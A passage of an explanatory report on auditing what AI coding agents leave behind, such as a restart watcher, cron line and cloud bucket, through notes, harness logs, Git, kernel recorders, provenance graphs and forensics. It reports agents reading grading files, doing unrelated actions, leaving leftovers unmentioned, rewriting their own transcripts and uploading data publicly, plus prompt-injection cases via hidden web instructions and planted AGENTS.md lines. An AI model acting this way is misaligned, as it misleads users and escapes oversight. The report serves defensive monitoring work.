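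OpenClaw gives no measurement of how often attacks get past these defenses, and its documentation says they do not guarantee immunity. Saha cites research that found simple rules and filters insufficient against planted instructions that stay inactive until something later triggers them. Claude Code has a narrower safeguard, which requires the user's approval before an instruction file in a shared project first imports text from outside the working directory.

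Strict rules can also block honest notes. If the testsite agent had looked up the cloud provider's instructions online while creating the bucket, OpenClaw would have treated what the agent wrote in the rest of that turn as untrusted, and dreaming would not have moved a note about the bucket into MEMORY.md.

Permissions still offer protection when a note is misclassified. Anthropic and OpenClaw tell users to enforce important limits through settings, because a memory file can influence an agent but not restrict it. A planted note can do less damage if the session that loads it lacks permission to delete a bucket or send an email.

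### The note that would have explained the watcher

At the end of the testsite session, the agent could have written this:

```
2026-11-23, session 7f3a in ~/testsite
Request: keep a test website running on port 8080.
Still active after this session:
- watch.sh: restarts the web server on port 8080
- cron line, every 10 minutes: restarts watch.sh
- PORT=8080 in the shell start-up file: affects new terminals
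- storage bucket testsite-logs: holds logs and costs money
Check that each item still exists. To remove them, delete the
cron line first, then stop watch.sh, then the web server.
Remove the PORT line. Ask before deleting the bucket.
```

This ten-line note covers all four questions about each leftover and lists the removal steps in an order that works. It leaves out process numbers, which the system may have reused. Whether the note would have helped depends on where the agent put it.

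| Location of the note | Would the session in billing load it? |
| --- | --- |
| CLAUDE.md in testsite | No |
| Claude Code's automatic memory for testsite | Only if both directories belong to the same Git repository, and then perhaps only the index line |
| Progress file in testsite | No, unless something directs the agent there |
| The user's personal CLAUDE.md, which applies to every project | Yes |
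| OpenClaw's daily note for November 23 | No, but a search for "8080" could find it |
| OpenClaw's MEMORY.md | Yes, if the same agent does both jobs and the note is trusted and within the size limit |

The most natural places for the note, in testsite itself, would have failed. The personal CLAUDE.md would have worked, but twenty notes of this length would reach Anthropic's recommended maximum of 200 lines, and every session would load all of them. A one-line entry pointing to a longer file would take less space, but it would have to mention port 8080, or the agent in billing would have no reason to open the file.

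A better place might be a comment at the top of watch.sh. The agent in billing would trace port 8080 to the web server and then to its parent, watch.sh. When it opened the script to see what it does, it would read about the cron line, the start-up file edit and the bucket, without a memory system having to load anything. Short comments beside the cron line and the PORT setting, and a label on the bucket, would help anyone who found one of those first.

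The agent would still have to write the comments, and the one in testsite didn't mention any of these leftovers even in its final message. A user could add an instruction to the personal CLAUDE.md asking agents to label anything that will outlast the session. Gloaguen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect agents to follow it, but those results are for instructions about programming tools, which an agent needs for the task at hand. A label benefits only a later session, so an agent that has finished the user's task may leave it out.

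## The view that actions should be recorded outside the agent

Some researchers use separate software to record an agent's actions as they happen, instead of asking the agent to leave labels or notes. That record doesn't depend on whether the agent takes careful notes, still has the details in its context after compaction, or reports honestly. It can also include information that was never in the agent's context, such as which files a downloaded script opened.

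*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent running a helper script that reads the user's login keys and uploads them. The agent's own log would contain only the command that ran the script, without the files it read or the upload's destination. To find out what agents did, the researchers ran the Codex harness inside a virtual machine and recorded its network traffic and system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system. Three models attempted 77 tasks three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%, neither of which the test results alone revealed.

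The paper also cites a case that OpenAI disclosed. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but it uploaded the data to a public paste site because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. The upload left a copy on someone else's server.

Recording software can run in the harness, in version control, in the operating system or on a remote provider's servers, and where it runs determines which events it can record.

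### Harness events and tool calls

The harness log can link a command to the model's reply and the user's request. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a more detailed log entry that ties each tool call to its session, the agent's plan and the permission that authorized it. An investigator could then list every call that used a particular permission after the plan changed.

But the harness log omits commands that the harness did not run itself. In the testsite example, it would show the agent launching the watcher on November 23, but not the watcher restarting the web server three days later. The log can also be wrong about outcomes. In the experiments in *Ring-0 by Default*, one harness reported that it had stopped a task whose process was still running.

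A tool call's name can mislead too. Nian and colleagues argue that a system cannot produce trustworthy action records if its tools accept unchecked input. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects in which 64% of the 617 security findings involved tools accepting unchecked input from the model. A log entry for a simple tool is weak evidence of what the agent did if the tool's input could also have run a shell command.

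The agent can sometimes alter the harness log. The harness and the agent's commands usually run under the same user account, and *Ring-0 by Default* found that two of three coding agents could rewrite their own transcripts when permission checks were off. Copying each event to another machine as it happens would protect the copy from later edits.

Combining logs from several harnesses is harder because their formats differ. *Soei* (2026) reports that coding tools' session logs are also incomplete and change format without notice. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) describes separate trace formats for Amazon's and OpenAI's agent products, and a common format from OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets standards for monitoring software.

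OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt at a shared vocabulary for recording what agents do. They represent each agent run, model call and tool call as a span, which is one timed step in a larger trace (*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, 2026). They also cover workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools (*The Two-Ledger Model*, 2026). The conventions were still in "Development" status in November 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells developers of existing recording software not to change the version of the conventions it emits by default, so two harnesses can both follow the conventions and still produce different fields.

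The standard's spans also carry no session identity that works across tools by default, as *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out. This matters for leftovers because if the user had worked in testsite with Claude Code and in billing with Cursor, somebody would have had to write extra software to join the two records.

### Version control and AI-written code

Git records which lines changed, when, and under whose name, and the commit message can explain why. For project files, this may be the most useful record, because it stays with the code and later developers already know how to read it.

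Git has no separate field for an AI author, so the usual workaround is to add a line at the end of the commit message. "Co-authored-by" is a common form, and Claude Code can add it automatically. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. Anyone can omit or edit these lines because they are ordinary text. They apply to the whole commit, so a reader can't tell which parts of the change the agent wrote, and they identify a session only if somebody adds its ID.

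The author's name on a Git commit is weak evidence of who made it. Git takes the name from a settings file, so an agent using the user's settings commits under the user's name. A cryptographic signature shows that the signer had access to a particular key, but an agent running under the user's account may have access to it too.

Git also misses anything nobody commits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) fills part of this gap by computing a fingerprint of each file before and after a run to detect changes. The researchers also recorded shell commands, but this alone missed the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files, so they added the harness's event stream. Comparing snapshots still wouldn't show which process changed a file, or reveal a file created and deleted between snapshots.

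### The operating system

A program has to ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Linux can write these requests to an audit log. It also supports eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel checks these small programs before loading them. They can discard irrelevant events and copy the rest to a log.

A system recorder can keep running after the agent session ends. In the testsite example, one would have logged the web server's restart at 03:17 on November 26 and the files that the watcher opened. For the watcher, the harness log contains only the command that launched it.

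Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentLoupe* that whether writing to the system's list of scheduled jobs is harmless or malicious depends on the prompt behind it. A conventional system log would show that a process under the user's account added a job, but it would not record the user's request, such as one for a website that stays up.

The recorder also has to be beyond the agent's control. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Agent-Warden* that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. Some OpenClaw agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment had administrator rights, and an agent with those rights could probably turn the recorder off.

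### Remote providers' logs

Local recording can show that the watcher contacted a cloud provider, but the provider has to record what happened on its own servers. A cloud audit log typically contains the operation, the time, the network address and the credential used. Coverage depends on the settings. For example, Amazon's CloudTrail records the creation of a storage bucket by default, but not each upload to it.

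If the agent used the user's ordinary key, the provider's log would attribute the testsite bucket to the user. A harness could instead obtain a temporary credential for each session and include the session's identifier in the credential's name, which would then appear in the provider's log. This works for services where the user has an account. A public web form has no field for a session identifier, which is why the Philadelphia police could not link the false tip to an agent session.

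For the four leftovers in testsite, the layers would contain roughly this:

| Leftover | Harness log | Git | System recorder | Provider's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watcher process | The launch and the request behind it | The script, if someone committed it | The launch and every later restart | Nothing about the process |
| Cron line | The command that added it | Nothing | The write and each later run | Nothing |
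| Start-up file edit | The edit | Nothing, unless the user keeps the file in Git | The write and each program that reads the file | Nothing |
| Storage bucket | The command that created it | Its name, if someone committed the script | Connections to the provider | Its creation, the credential used, and perhaps the uploads |

No single column covers all four questions for every leftover. The harness log comes closest on the day of the session, but it does not show what is still running a week later.

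### Tracing the busy port to a request

A provenance graph joins these records by linking each thing or event to what caused it. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard provides a common vocabulary. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's three main kinds of node. An entity is data or another thing, an activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is the person or thing responsible for an activity. "Agent" is broader here than elsewhere because it includes people.

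PROV's arrows point backward, from a result to its origins. In the chain below, each line gives the relation to the line above it:

```
Listening socket on port 8080                     entity
was generated by:   web server, process 61507     activity
was informed by:    watcher, process 48213        activity
used:               watch.sh                      entity
was generated by:   tool call that wrote it       activity
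was informed by:    model call                    activity
used:               the user's request            entity
was attributed to:  the user                      agent
```

The tool call is also linked to the coding agent in session 7f3a, which acted on behalf of the user. Other links would connect that session to the cron line, the start-up file and the bucket. An investigator who started from the port could therefore trace it back to the request, then follow the other links forward to find everything else the session left.

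A system recorder can supply the first half of the chain, and the harness log can supply the second. An auditor can join the two records at watch.sh because both record when the agent wrote it. *Minos* (2026) describes using system records this way as standard practice in security, where investigators turn kernel audit logs into a graph of processes and files and trace an attack backward through it.

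The graph would also remain useful after the reboot that made the process list useless. Cron would restart the watcher from a crontab line that a tool call in session 7f3a had written. The crontab file connects the watcher to that session even though the original processes are gone, provided that somebody kept the records and can still match them to the file.

Souza and colleagues extended PROV with nodes for prompts, model calls, responses and tool executions. They applied it to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent chooses settings for each layer and every decision influences the next. A researcher who finds a bad layer can trace it back through earlier decisions to the prompts and sensor data. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still unfinished, and the evaluation was preliminary.

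Their software records a tool when its developer adds a marker line to the tool's code. This works well for tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but poorly for a coding agent's shell tool, whose input is a command and whose output is text. Neither includes what the watcher does later. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) builds a comparable graph for OpenClaw, using a plugin that captures how OpenClaw assembles each prompt and how the model's output influences later steps.

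### Dependency explosion

A system recorder can record that a process read one file and later wrote another, but it usually can't determine whether the first file affected the second. To avoid missing a real link, the recorder may link every output to everything the process had already read. For a long-running process, this produces so many links that the resulting graph is useless, a problem known as dependency explosion.

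Suppose a harness stays open all day and handles 100 unrelated requests, reading one file and writing one file for each. There are 100 real links. A recorder that connects each output to all earlier inputs would draw

1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050

links, of which more than 98% are false.

Cui and colleagues show how such links spread. Their system marks the monitored agent's process, then applies a simple rule whenever information may pass from *u* to *v*:

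mark(*v*) ← mark(*v*) OR mark(*u*).

A new process inherits its parent's mark. The mark spreads from a process to any regular file it writes, and from a file to any process that reads it. When a marked process exits, its parent also becomes marked, even if the parent ignored its output. Cui and colleagues accept some false links so that they can track short-lived helper processes.

In testsite, the cron line would cause trouble under this rule. Once cron read the marked crontab, cron itself would be marked, and so would every job it later started for any user, including a nightly backup unrelated to testsite. The start-up file would cause more trouble because every new terminal reads it, so within a day most of the user's work might appear to descend from the agent session.

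One remedy is to divide a long-running process into shorter units. Bao and colleagues give each independent prompt a new label and keep only a reference to the old one, so an investigator can see a possible influence without merging the two histories. Their system prevents an older label from replacing a newer one, and users can exclude noisy files or make labels expire. They acknowledge that explosion remains a risk and that they haven't measured how often their labels are wrong.

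Dividing a harness by prompt helps less when several requests share one conversation, because an old file may still be in the model's context and could have influenced a later action. The recorder can show that the file was in context, but not whether it affected the action.

### Systems that link requests to later events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines model requests with system events without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF to read messages to the model before encryption and messages from it after decryption, and records what the agent's processes do. It links a model's reply to later events by following the tree of child processes, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching file names or commands in the reply. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions caused an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded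 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second model, which identified the attack.

AgentSight could link the testsite agent's reply to the launch of the watcher. It would probably lose that link once cron restarted the watcher, because cron is outside the agent's process tree and the delay is far longer than half a second.

AgentLoupe attaches the link to the file instead. For the cron line, it would work like this:

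1. AgentLoupe reads the prompt before encryption and gives it a numbered label.
2. The label passes from the harness to the shell it starts, and from the shell to the files that the shell writes.
3. When cron later opens the crontab, it receives the label.
4. Cron passes the label to the watcher, which passes it to the web server.

Bao and colleagues tested almost this case. An agent installed an hourly cron job that opened a connection to an attacker, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the model exchange that had produced the script. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, and a later session read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the command to the earlier session. These are the most direct demonstrations here that a recorder can follow an artifact across sessions, but they are only two cases. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's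 design that it would fail on both, but they leave a comparison in the same environment to future work.

Agent-Warden follows processes and files without reading prompts. Cui and colleagues had an agent's script write and rename a file, which an unrelated program then read. A trace from Langfuse, a tool that records events inside instrumented applications, ended before that program read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two kinds of computer, with each of its two ways of storing marks. This is better evidence of repeatability than a single case study, although every run used the same prepared chain. Agent-Warden's file marks disappear at a reboot, and can disappear earlier if the kernel runs short of memory. Saving them with the file would avoid this but add some overhead.

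| System | Tested by | Added running time | Coverage in tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4–4.9% | Three case studies |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 0.2–3.5% | Full chain in 120 of 120 runs |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | 4.5–8.0% | Two case studies |
| AgentSpy | Bühler and colleagues | No significant difference | Four of five attack categories, with no false alarms in 50 runs |

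The percentages come from different workloads, so they shouldn't be used to rank the systems. AgentSpy also has a different purpose. It stops recording when the agent's run ends and then shuts down the virtual machine, so it can record that an agent added a cron job but not what the job would have done the next day.

### Joining records without guessing

Matching two logs by time is risky when several agents work at once. Wong and Chen (2026) warn in *ExecWeave* that a false match can blame one agent for another's action, and that this may do more harm than admitting the answer is unknown. ExecWeave keeps what the agent reported separate from what the machine recorded. It links a tool call to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and labels the link as an inference. If two processes fit, it leaves the link blank.

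This rule can still fail if the recorder missed the right process. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from a test record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the tool call to the wrong one. ExecWeave's portable collector can miss processes because it checks for running ones only at intervals. With checks every 500 milliseconds, it detected a program lasting about a quarter of a second in 13 of 30 trials, and one lasting about 16 milliseconds in none. An agent's short shell commands can easily finish between two checks, so the collector might miss the command that created the watcher, even though it would easily detect the watcher itself.

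### What the June 2026 survey found missing

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and why. None of the 25 benchmark entries in its catalog tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory updates and answers to external changes and recovery. Benchmarks for tool use and memory tend to cover their own subjects well, but no group of benchmarks has strong coverage of the links between events or of repairing damage afterward. An investigator needs both for the watcher, which began as a tool call in one session and caused a fault in another.

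According to Wang and colleagues, filling the gap requires researchers to publish correct answers for the links themselves and runs that others can replay, rather than more tasks of the existing kind. The works they reviewed share no agreed definition of even the obvious measure, the share of real events that a trace contains. It is hard to calculate because the missing events are not in the trace. They suggest running agents in a test harness that records everything and scoring other recorders against it.

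The survey also separates links by how they arise. The harness or another part of the running system can log some links directly, such as which file a tool call produced. A person or model has to infer others afterward, and the agent merely declares some itself. An inferred link remains an inference however detailed the log is. To learn whether an old note caused an action, a researcher has to remove the note, rerun the step and see whether the action changes. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step, rather than every token, and spending the remaining budget on the ability to replay runs.

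Their conclusions apply to the works they collected, which they found by following citations from 15 starting points. No independent second reviewer checked their ratings, and 17 of the 71 works had not been peer-reviewed. A benchmark that covers the whole chain could exist outside the catalog, but none of the case studies in the newer AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden papers comes close to being one.

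### Volume, cost and shared accounts

Recording everything can slow programs down and take up a lot of storage. Wong and Chen measured their portable collector on workloads that mostly read files, wrote files and started short programs. The median increase in running time ranged from 62.3% to 408.8%. The longest workload took 6.7 seconds with recording on and produced 12.4 MiB of records, or about 6.5 GiB per hour. An ordinary agent session would probably produce much less per hour, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

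The systems that use eBPF had far lower overheads, so overhead is a weaker objection on Linux machines where the user can install them. They can also record less data by ignoring processes unconnected to an agent. But that filter has to follow links through files as well as child processes, or it will discard the record of cron restarting the watcher. On other operating systems, the user may have to accept a slower or less complete recorder. ExecWeave's portable collector supports macOS and Windows, but Wong and Chen tested it only on Linux.

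Detailed records can also contain source code, passwords and private messages. *Tracing the Messy Middle* notes that many monitoring services assume they can send prompts to a central collector, which is often unacceptable for coding agents. A recorder could keep the full text on the user's machine and send out only identifiers, times and links. An investigator could then tell that session 7f3a created the bucket, but would need access to the machine to read the request.

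Another objection is that an accurate log can still name the wrong party, because agents usually act under a person's account. Labels such as AgentLoupe's avoid this on one machine because they follow the prompt and ignore the user name, but they aren't sent to a cloud provider, which receives only the credential. Temporary credentials for each session would help there. *The Two-Ledger Model* also mentions a draft internet standard for tokens that carry a signed chain of delegation to an AI agent and a spending limit. A provider that accepted such tokens could record who delegated the work and which agent did it.

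On the local machine, the simplest remedy is to give agents their own operating-system account. Files, processes and scheduled jobs would then carry the agent's account name, although sessions sharing that account would still need separate identifiers. The user would have to grant the account access to each project, which is inconvenient. In the testsite example, a separate account would also have prevented part of the problem, because the agent would have put PORT=8080 in its own start-up file, which the user's billing server would not have read.

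## The view that events can be reconstructed from the traces

An outside recorder helps only if someone installed it before the agent acted, and nobody had done that on the machine with the watcher. The machine still holds evidence, because computers keep data about what happens on them for reasons unrelated to audits. The file system records when each file last changed, which helps backup programs find new versions. Cron uses a table that lists the jobs to run. The harness saves a transcript so that the user can resume the conversation, and the cloud provider meters the bucket to bill for it. Each of these is a trace, meaning data from which someone can infer that an action took place, whether or not anyone recorded it for that purpose.

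Investigators have decades of practice in reading traces, much of it from cases where an intruder was trying to hide. An agent that leaves a cron job behind usually isn't hiding anything. Several programs also record traces independently, so a false entry from one may conflict with entries from the others. Investigators can use traces to answer questions that nobody had in mind when setting up a recorder. If this view is right, an ordinary machine is already fairly auditable, and auditing it requires someone who knows where to look.

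The 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides an investigation into four phases: collecting data, examining it for relevant items, analyzing what they mean and reporting the result. The guide covers older storage media such as floppy disks, but most of its advice applies just as well to a machine that runs an agent.

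### Collecting the most short-lived evidence first

A network connection may last for seconds and a backup for years. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, therefore advise investigators to start with whatever will disappear soonest. Their guidelines, which usually go by the name RFC 3227, give this order of volatility for a typical computer:

1. the processor's registers and cache
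2. memory, the list of running processes and the network tables
3. temporary file systems
4. the disk
5. relevant logs on other machines
6. the physical setup and network layout
7. archives, such as backup media

NIST gives a more detailed order for collecting data from a running machine. Network connections come first because they can time out, followed by login sessions, the contents of memory, running processes, open files, network settings and the system time.

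Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence. The user in billing would probably do the opposite. The obvious way to free port 8080 is to stop the web server, which removes the process entry that leads to the watcher. If the server comes back, the obvious next step is to restart the machine, which also removes the watcher's start time and environment.

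Collecting evidence also changes it. Any command on a live machine alters its memory, and opening a file can update the file's access time. Both guides recommend running trusted tools from read-only media, and NIST suggests sending the output to another drive or machine. Agents fall short of this standard. The one in billing would use the machine's own programs, write its transcript to the disk it was examining, and perhaps update the access times of hundreds of files with a single text search. These changes hardly matter for a busy port, but they could matter if an employer wanted to establish who had created an expensive bucket. The investigator would then also need a chain of custody, a log of who found each item, who handled it and when, and how they stored it.

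The clock on the user's machine also needs checking. If it runs four minutes slow, the provider's log will place the bucket's creation four minutes after the command that created it. Brezinski and Killalea advise recording the clock's error during collection, so that someone can line up the two records later.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order of volatility for AI systems, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the chips that run the model comes first, followed by the text in the context window, network traffic in transit, and the memory of the machine that runs the agent. Logs come next, then searchable document stores, and then saved tool calls and agent memory. The model's weights and training data last longest. Investigators can often get the most volatile evidence only if someone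 arranged to capture it in advance. The longest-lasting evidence usually stays with the company that made the model, and the person who first notices the harm may not have access to either kind.

This is a serious problem in their main example, an invented case in which a financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, because the cause could be in the training data. It matters less for a leftover such as a cron line, because the saved tool call needed to learn which session added it is normally on the user's own disk. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, had only the agent's output, a situation Dehghantanha and Homayoun call black-box access. There is no standard procedure for obtaining more evidence from a model's maker.

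### Disk images and timelines

A disk image is a copy of every bit on a disk, including the space that no current file occupies. An ordinary backup copies only the files the system lists, so it misses deleted files whose contents are still on the disk.

The examiner connects the original disk through a write-blocker, a device or program that stops the computer from changing the disk. The examiner then computes a hash of the disk, a short value that changes if even one bit of the data does. If the copy has the same hash, it is exact, and the examiner does all further work on it.

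NIST advises against imaging the whole physical disk of a running machine because the contents change during copying. The examiner therefore saves the live data first and then shuts the machine down. But an orderly shutdown deletes temporary files, and cutting the power can corrupt open files.

The next step is to put events in order. Unix systems keep three times for each file: when its contents last changed, when someone last read it, and when its metadata, such as its owner or permissions, last changed. Combined with the process list and the provider's log, the times for the watcher might look like this:

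```
Nov 23  13:58  provider's log  creation of bucket testsite-logs
        14:01  file system     last change to watch.sh
        14:02  process list    start of the watcher
        14:03  file system     last change to the user's cron table
        14:05  file system     last change to the shell start-up file
Nov 26  03:17  process list    start of the current web server
```

Five events within seven minutes suggest a common cause. But none of the entries identifies a session, and the user could have been editing the start-up file in another window at the time.

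File times are also easy to lose. Each field holds only the latest value, so if an installer had added a line to the start-up file on November 27, the file would have dropped out of the cluster. NIST warns that clocks can be wrong, that some systems record times coarsely, and that an attacker may have altered them. Ordinary work can also leave misleading times. Switching Git branches gives rewritten files the current time, while unpacking an archive may restore times from years ago.

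A backup from before November 23 would help more than any timestamp. The investigator could compare the old and new versions of the start-up file and the cron table to find the lines added since then, even if someone had edited both files in the meantime.

### Where programs arrange to restart

When a process keeps coming back, the investigator looks for whatever restarts it. NIST notes that a system's list of scheduled jobs can show each job's program, arguments and times. Linux and macOS have several other places to check:

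| Place | When it takes effect | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's cron table | At set times | The output of `crontab -l` |
| System cron files | At set times | /etc/crontab and /etc/cron.d |
| systemd services and timers | At startup, at login or at set times | /etc/systemd/system and ~/.config/systemd/user |
| launchd jobs on macOS | At startup, at login or at set times | The LaunchDaemons and LaunchAgents folders |
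| Shell start-up files | In each new terminal | .bashrc, .zshrc and .profile |
| Desktop autostart entries on Linux | At login | ~/.config/autostart |
| The harness's own scheduler | At set times or at a regular check-in | In OpenClaw, cron/jobs.json and HEARTBEAT.md |

An investigator could easily miss the last row, because `crontab -l` lists only one user's cron jobs. A cron line doesn't show when it was added, but on many Linux systems the crontab command writes to the system log each time it replaces a user's table. If that log still exists, it can date the watcher's cron line even after a later edit changes the table's timestamp.

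### The OpenClaw study

These methods work on any computer, but an agent also has its own files, and an investigator has to know what they mean. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) explained OpenClaw's files in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, which they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

The researchers studied OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13. They read its source code to learn where it might store data, then carried out one action at a time, including installing and setting up OpenClaw, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and starting subagents. They saved a disk image before the first action and after each one. They then compared consecutive images, filtering out the system's background activity, to see which files each action had affected.

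To compare the images, they used The Sleuth Kit, a set of forensic programs, together with a script that detects five kinds of change: creation, deletion, renaming, new contents and new timestamps. Finally, they opened the affected files and checked the contents against what they had typed. These were the main locations:

| Location | Contents | What it can show about a leftover |
| --- | --- | --- |
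| agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl | Transcripts | The command that made it and the request before that |
| agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json | An index of sessions | Which transcript to read, and which session started a subagent |
| openclaw.json and its backups | Current and earlier settings | What the agent could do at the time |
| workspace/*.md and workspace/memory/ | Instructions, persona and memory | What the agent may have had in its context |
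| cron/jobs.json and cron/runs/ | Scheduled jobs and their history | Actions that no user message set off |
| subagents/runs.json | Delegated tasks | When a subagent ran and on what task |
| /tmp/openclaw/*.log | Runtime events | Whether the transcript is missing a tool call |

All but the last are in .openclaw, a hidden folder in the user's home directory.

Gruber and Hilgert consider the transcripts the richest source. Each tool call has an identifier, and its result carries the same one, so an investigator can pair a command with its output. When a session is deleted, OpenClaw keeps the transcript, adds ".deleted" and the time to the file's name, and removes the session from the index. Someone who read only the index would miss the conversation, but a listing of the folder would show the file and when the session was deleted.

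The runtime logs are less durable. OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when its logger starts or the logger's settings change, so an investigator who restarted OpenClaw before copying the logs could destroy them. The logs matter because they record the start and end of tool calls separately from the transcript. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript. A week after the watcher started, that check would probably be impossible.

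The transcripts can also be misleading about who made a request. When an agent delegates work, the subagent's transcript labels the task as a message from the user, although the user may never have seen it. The investigator has to follow the link to the parent session to find out what the user wrote.

Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five "planes". If the testsite agent had been OpenClaw, each plane would have answered a different question about the watcher:

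| Plane | Evidence in OpenClaw | Question about the watcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text in the transcripts | Why did the agent choose a watcher? |
| Identity and configuration | Settings and persona files | Did it have permission to run shell commands? |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files and the search database | Did an earlier note mention port 8080? |
| Communication and input/output | Messages, attachments and channel settings | What did the user ask for, and what did the agent reply? |
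| Actions and effects | Tool calls, results and job histories | Which commands created the leftovers? |

They checked the scheme against published lists of evidence from two other systems, Microsoft's AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app, and every AI-specific item fit one of its categories. The categories are broad enough to fit almost any list, so the check only weakly supports the scheme as a theory. The scheme may be more useful as a checklist that keeps investigators from overlooking a kind of evidence.

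The researchers also released a program called artifact-examiner, which merges an OpenClaw installation's logs, transcripts and settings changes into one timeline and can flag differences between the logs and the transcripts. They report that it saved them manual work but don't say how much.

Gruber and Hilgert performed every action themselves, so their study establishes where the evidence is, but not how often an investigator who didn't already know what happened would reconstruct it correctly. They used one operating system and did not test how long the evidence lasts. OpenClaw was also changing quickly while they worked. By November 2026 it was storing ownership rows for durable processes, and their catalog predates this evidence.

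### What the saved files leave out

OpenClaw doesn't store the full text it assembled for the model at each step. It sometimes keeps a list of the instruction and memory files it included, but the list may describe only the latest state. If the agent read or edited a file with its own tools, the transcript contains what it read or wrote, so an investigator can partly rebuild older versions. A user's direct edits to the same file leave no such record.

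The reasoning text is incomplete too. OpenClaw saves whatever the model's provider returns, and several providers return only a summary or an encrypted version that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detailed and useful, but a different model might have left much less.

They also found that the same request doesn't always leave the same traces. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, depending on what else was in its context. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, while the choice of tools and the contents of memory files varied. Random variation in the model's output, changes in its context and responses from outside services can all contribute to these differences.

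An investigator therefore can't test a theory by giving the suspected request to a fresh agent. Suppose the theory is that a request to keep a website running produced the watcher. If the fresh agent registers a systemd service instead, the first agent may still have written the watcher. Even a similar watcher from the fresh agent wouldn't settle the question, because the original could have come from somewhere else.

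These gaps are less of a problem for tracing leftovers than they may seem. An investigator can connect a cron line to a session and a request without knowing everything in the context window or why the model used cron. Deciding whether the agent, its user or its maker was at fault would require much more information.

### What a disk image misses

Gruber and Hilgert excluded memory and network traffic from their study. A disk image of the watcher's machine would contain watch.sh, the cron table and the start-up file, but no process list, so an examiner could not tell from it whether the watcher was running or which program was using port 8080. If the agent had started the watcher with a single long command and no script file, the transcript might be the only trace of it on the disk.

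Capturing memory from a running computer fills part of this gap. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on the user's own computer. The researchers took disk images before and after installing each program and its models, on Windows 11 and Ubuntu 24.04. They also captured memory during conversations, because a prompt may never reach the disk. With a local model, no provider has a copy of the prompt either.

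An earlier study suggests that a computer's memory is an unreliable substitute for saved records. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) studied a framework in which several agents work on a task by messaging one another. On a Windows 10 virtual machine, they gave a pair of agents three tasks: writing code to count prime numbers, writing a marketing email for car insurance, and giving examples of C++ code that might crash a program. They recorded the network traffic, stopped each run after the agents had exchanged three messages, and immediately saved the machine's disk and memory.

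The disk showed that someone had installed AutoGen and when. The network traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers but not their contents, which were encrypted. Parts of the model's responses turned up in memory, but not consistently from task to task. Walker and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to link a piece of output to a particular machine, and left open whether an investigator could distinguish an agent's prompts from a person's. They had captured memory within moments of each run, and their prospects would have been worse a week later.

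AutoGen once had a logging function, but its developers had deprecated it by the time of the study. Gruber and Hilgert add that Walker and colleagues didn't look for reasoning text or structured records of actions, so the two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers searched for different things. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that traces exist whether or not anyone planned for them. OpenClaw was much easier to investigate largely because its developers had decided to save every conversation. Ordinary system traces could show that AutoGen had been on a machine, but not what its agents had done.

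### Coding agents' transcripts as evidence

Most coding agents resemble OpenClaw in this respect. *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post by a forensic practitioner, recommends that investigators collect Claude Code's transcripts along with a machine's other evidence. The transcripts include each command with its time, working directory and output. Claude Code keeps them by default, and investigators don't have to ask Anthropic for a copy. In the practitioner's lab, one simple request led to 97 commands, which suggests how much a user may approve without reading.

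*Lab Notes* also warns that only ordinary file permissions protect the files from editing or deletion, and suggests setting an alert for bulk changes.

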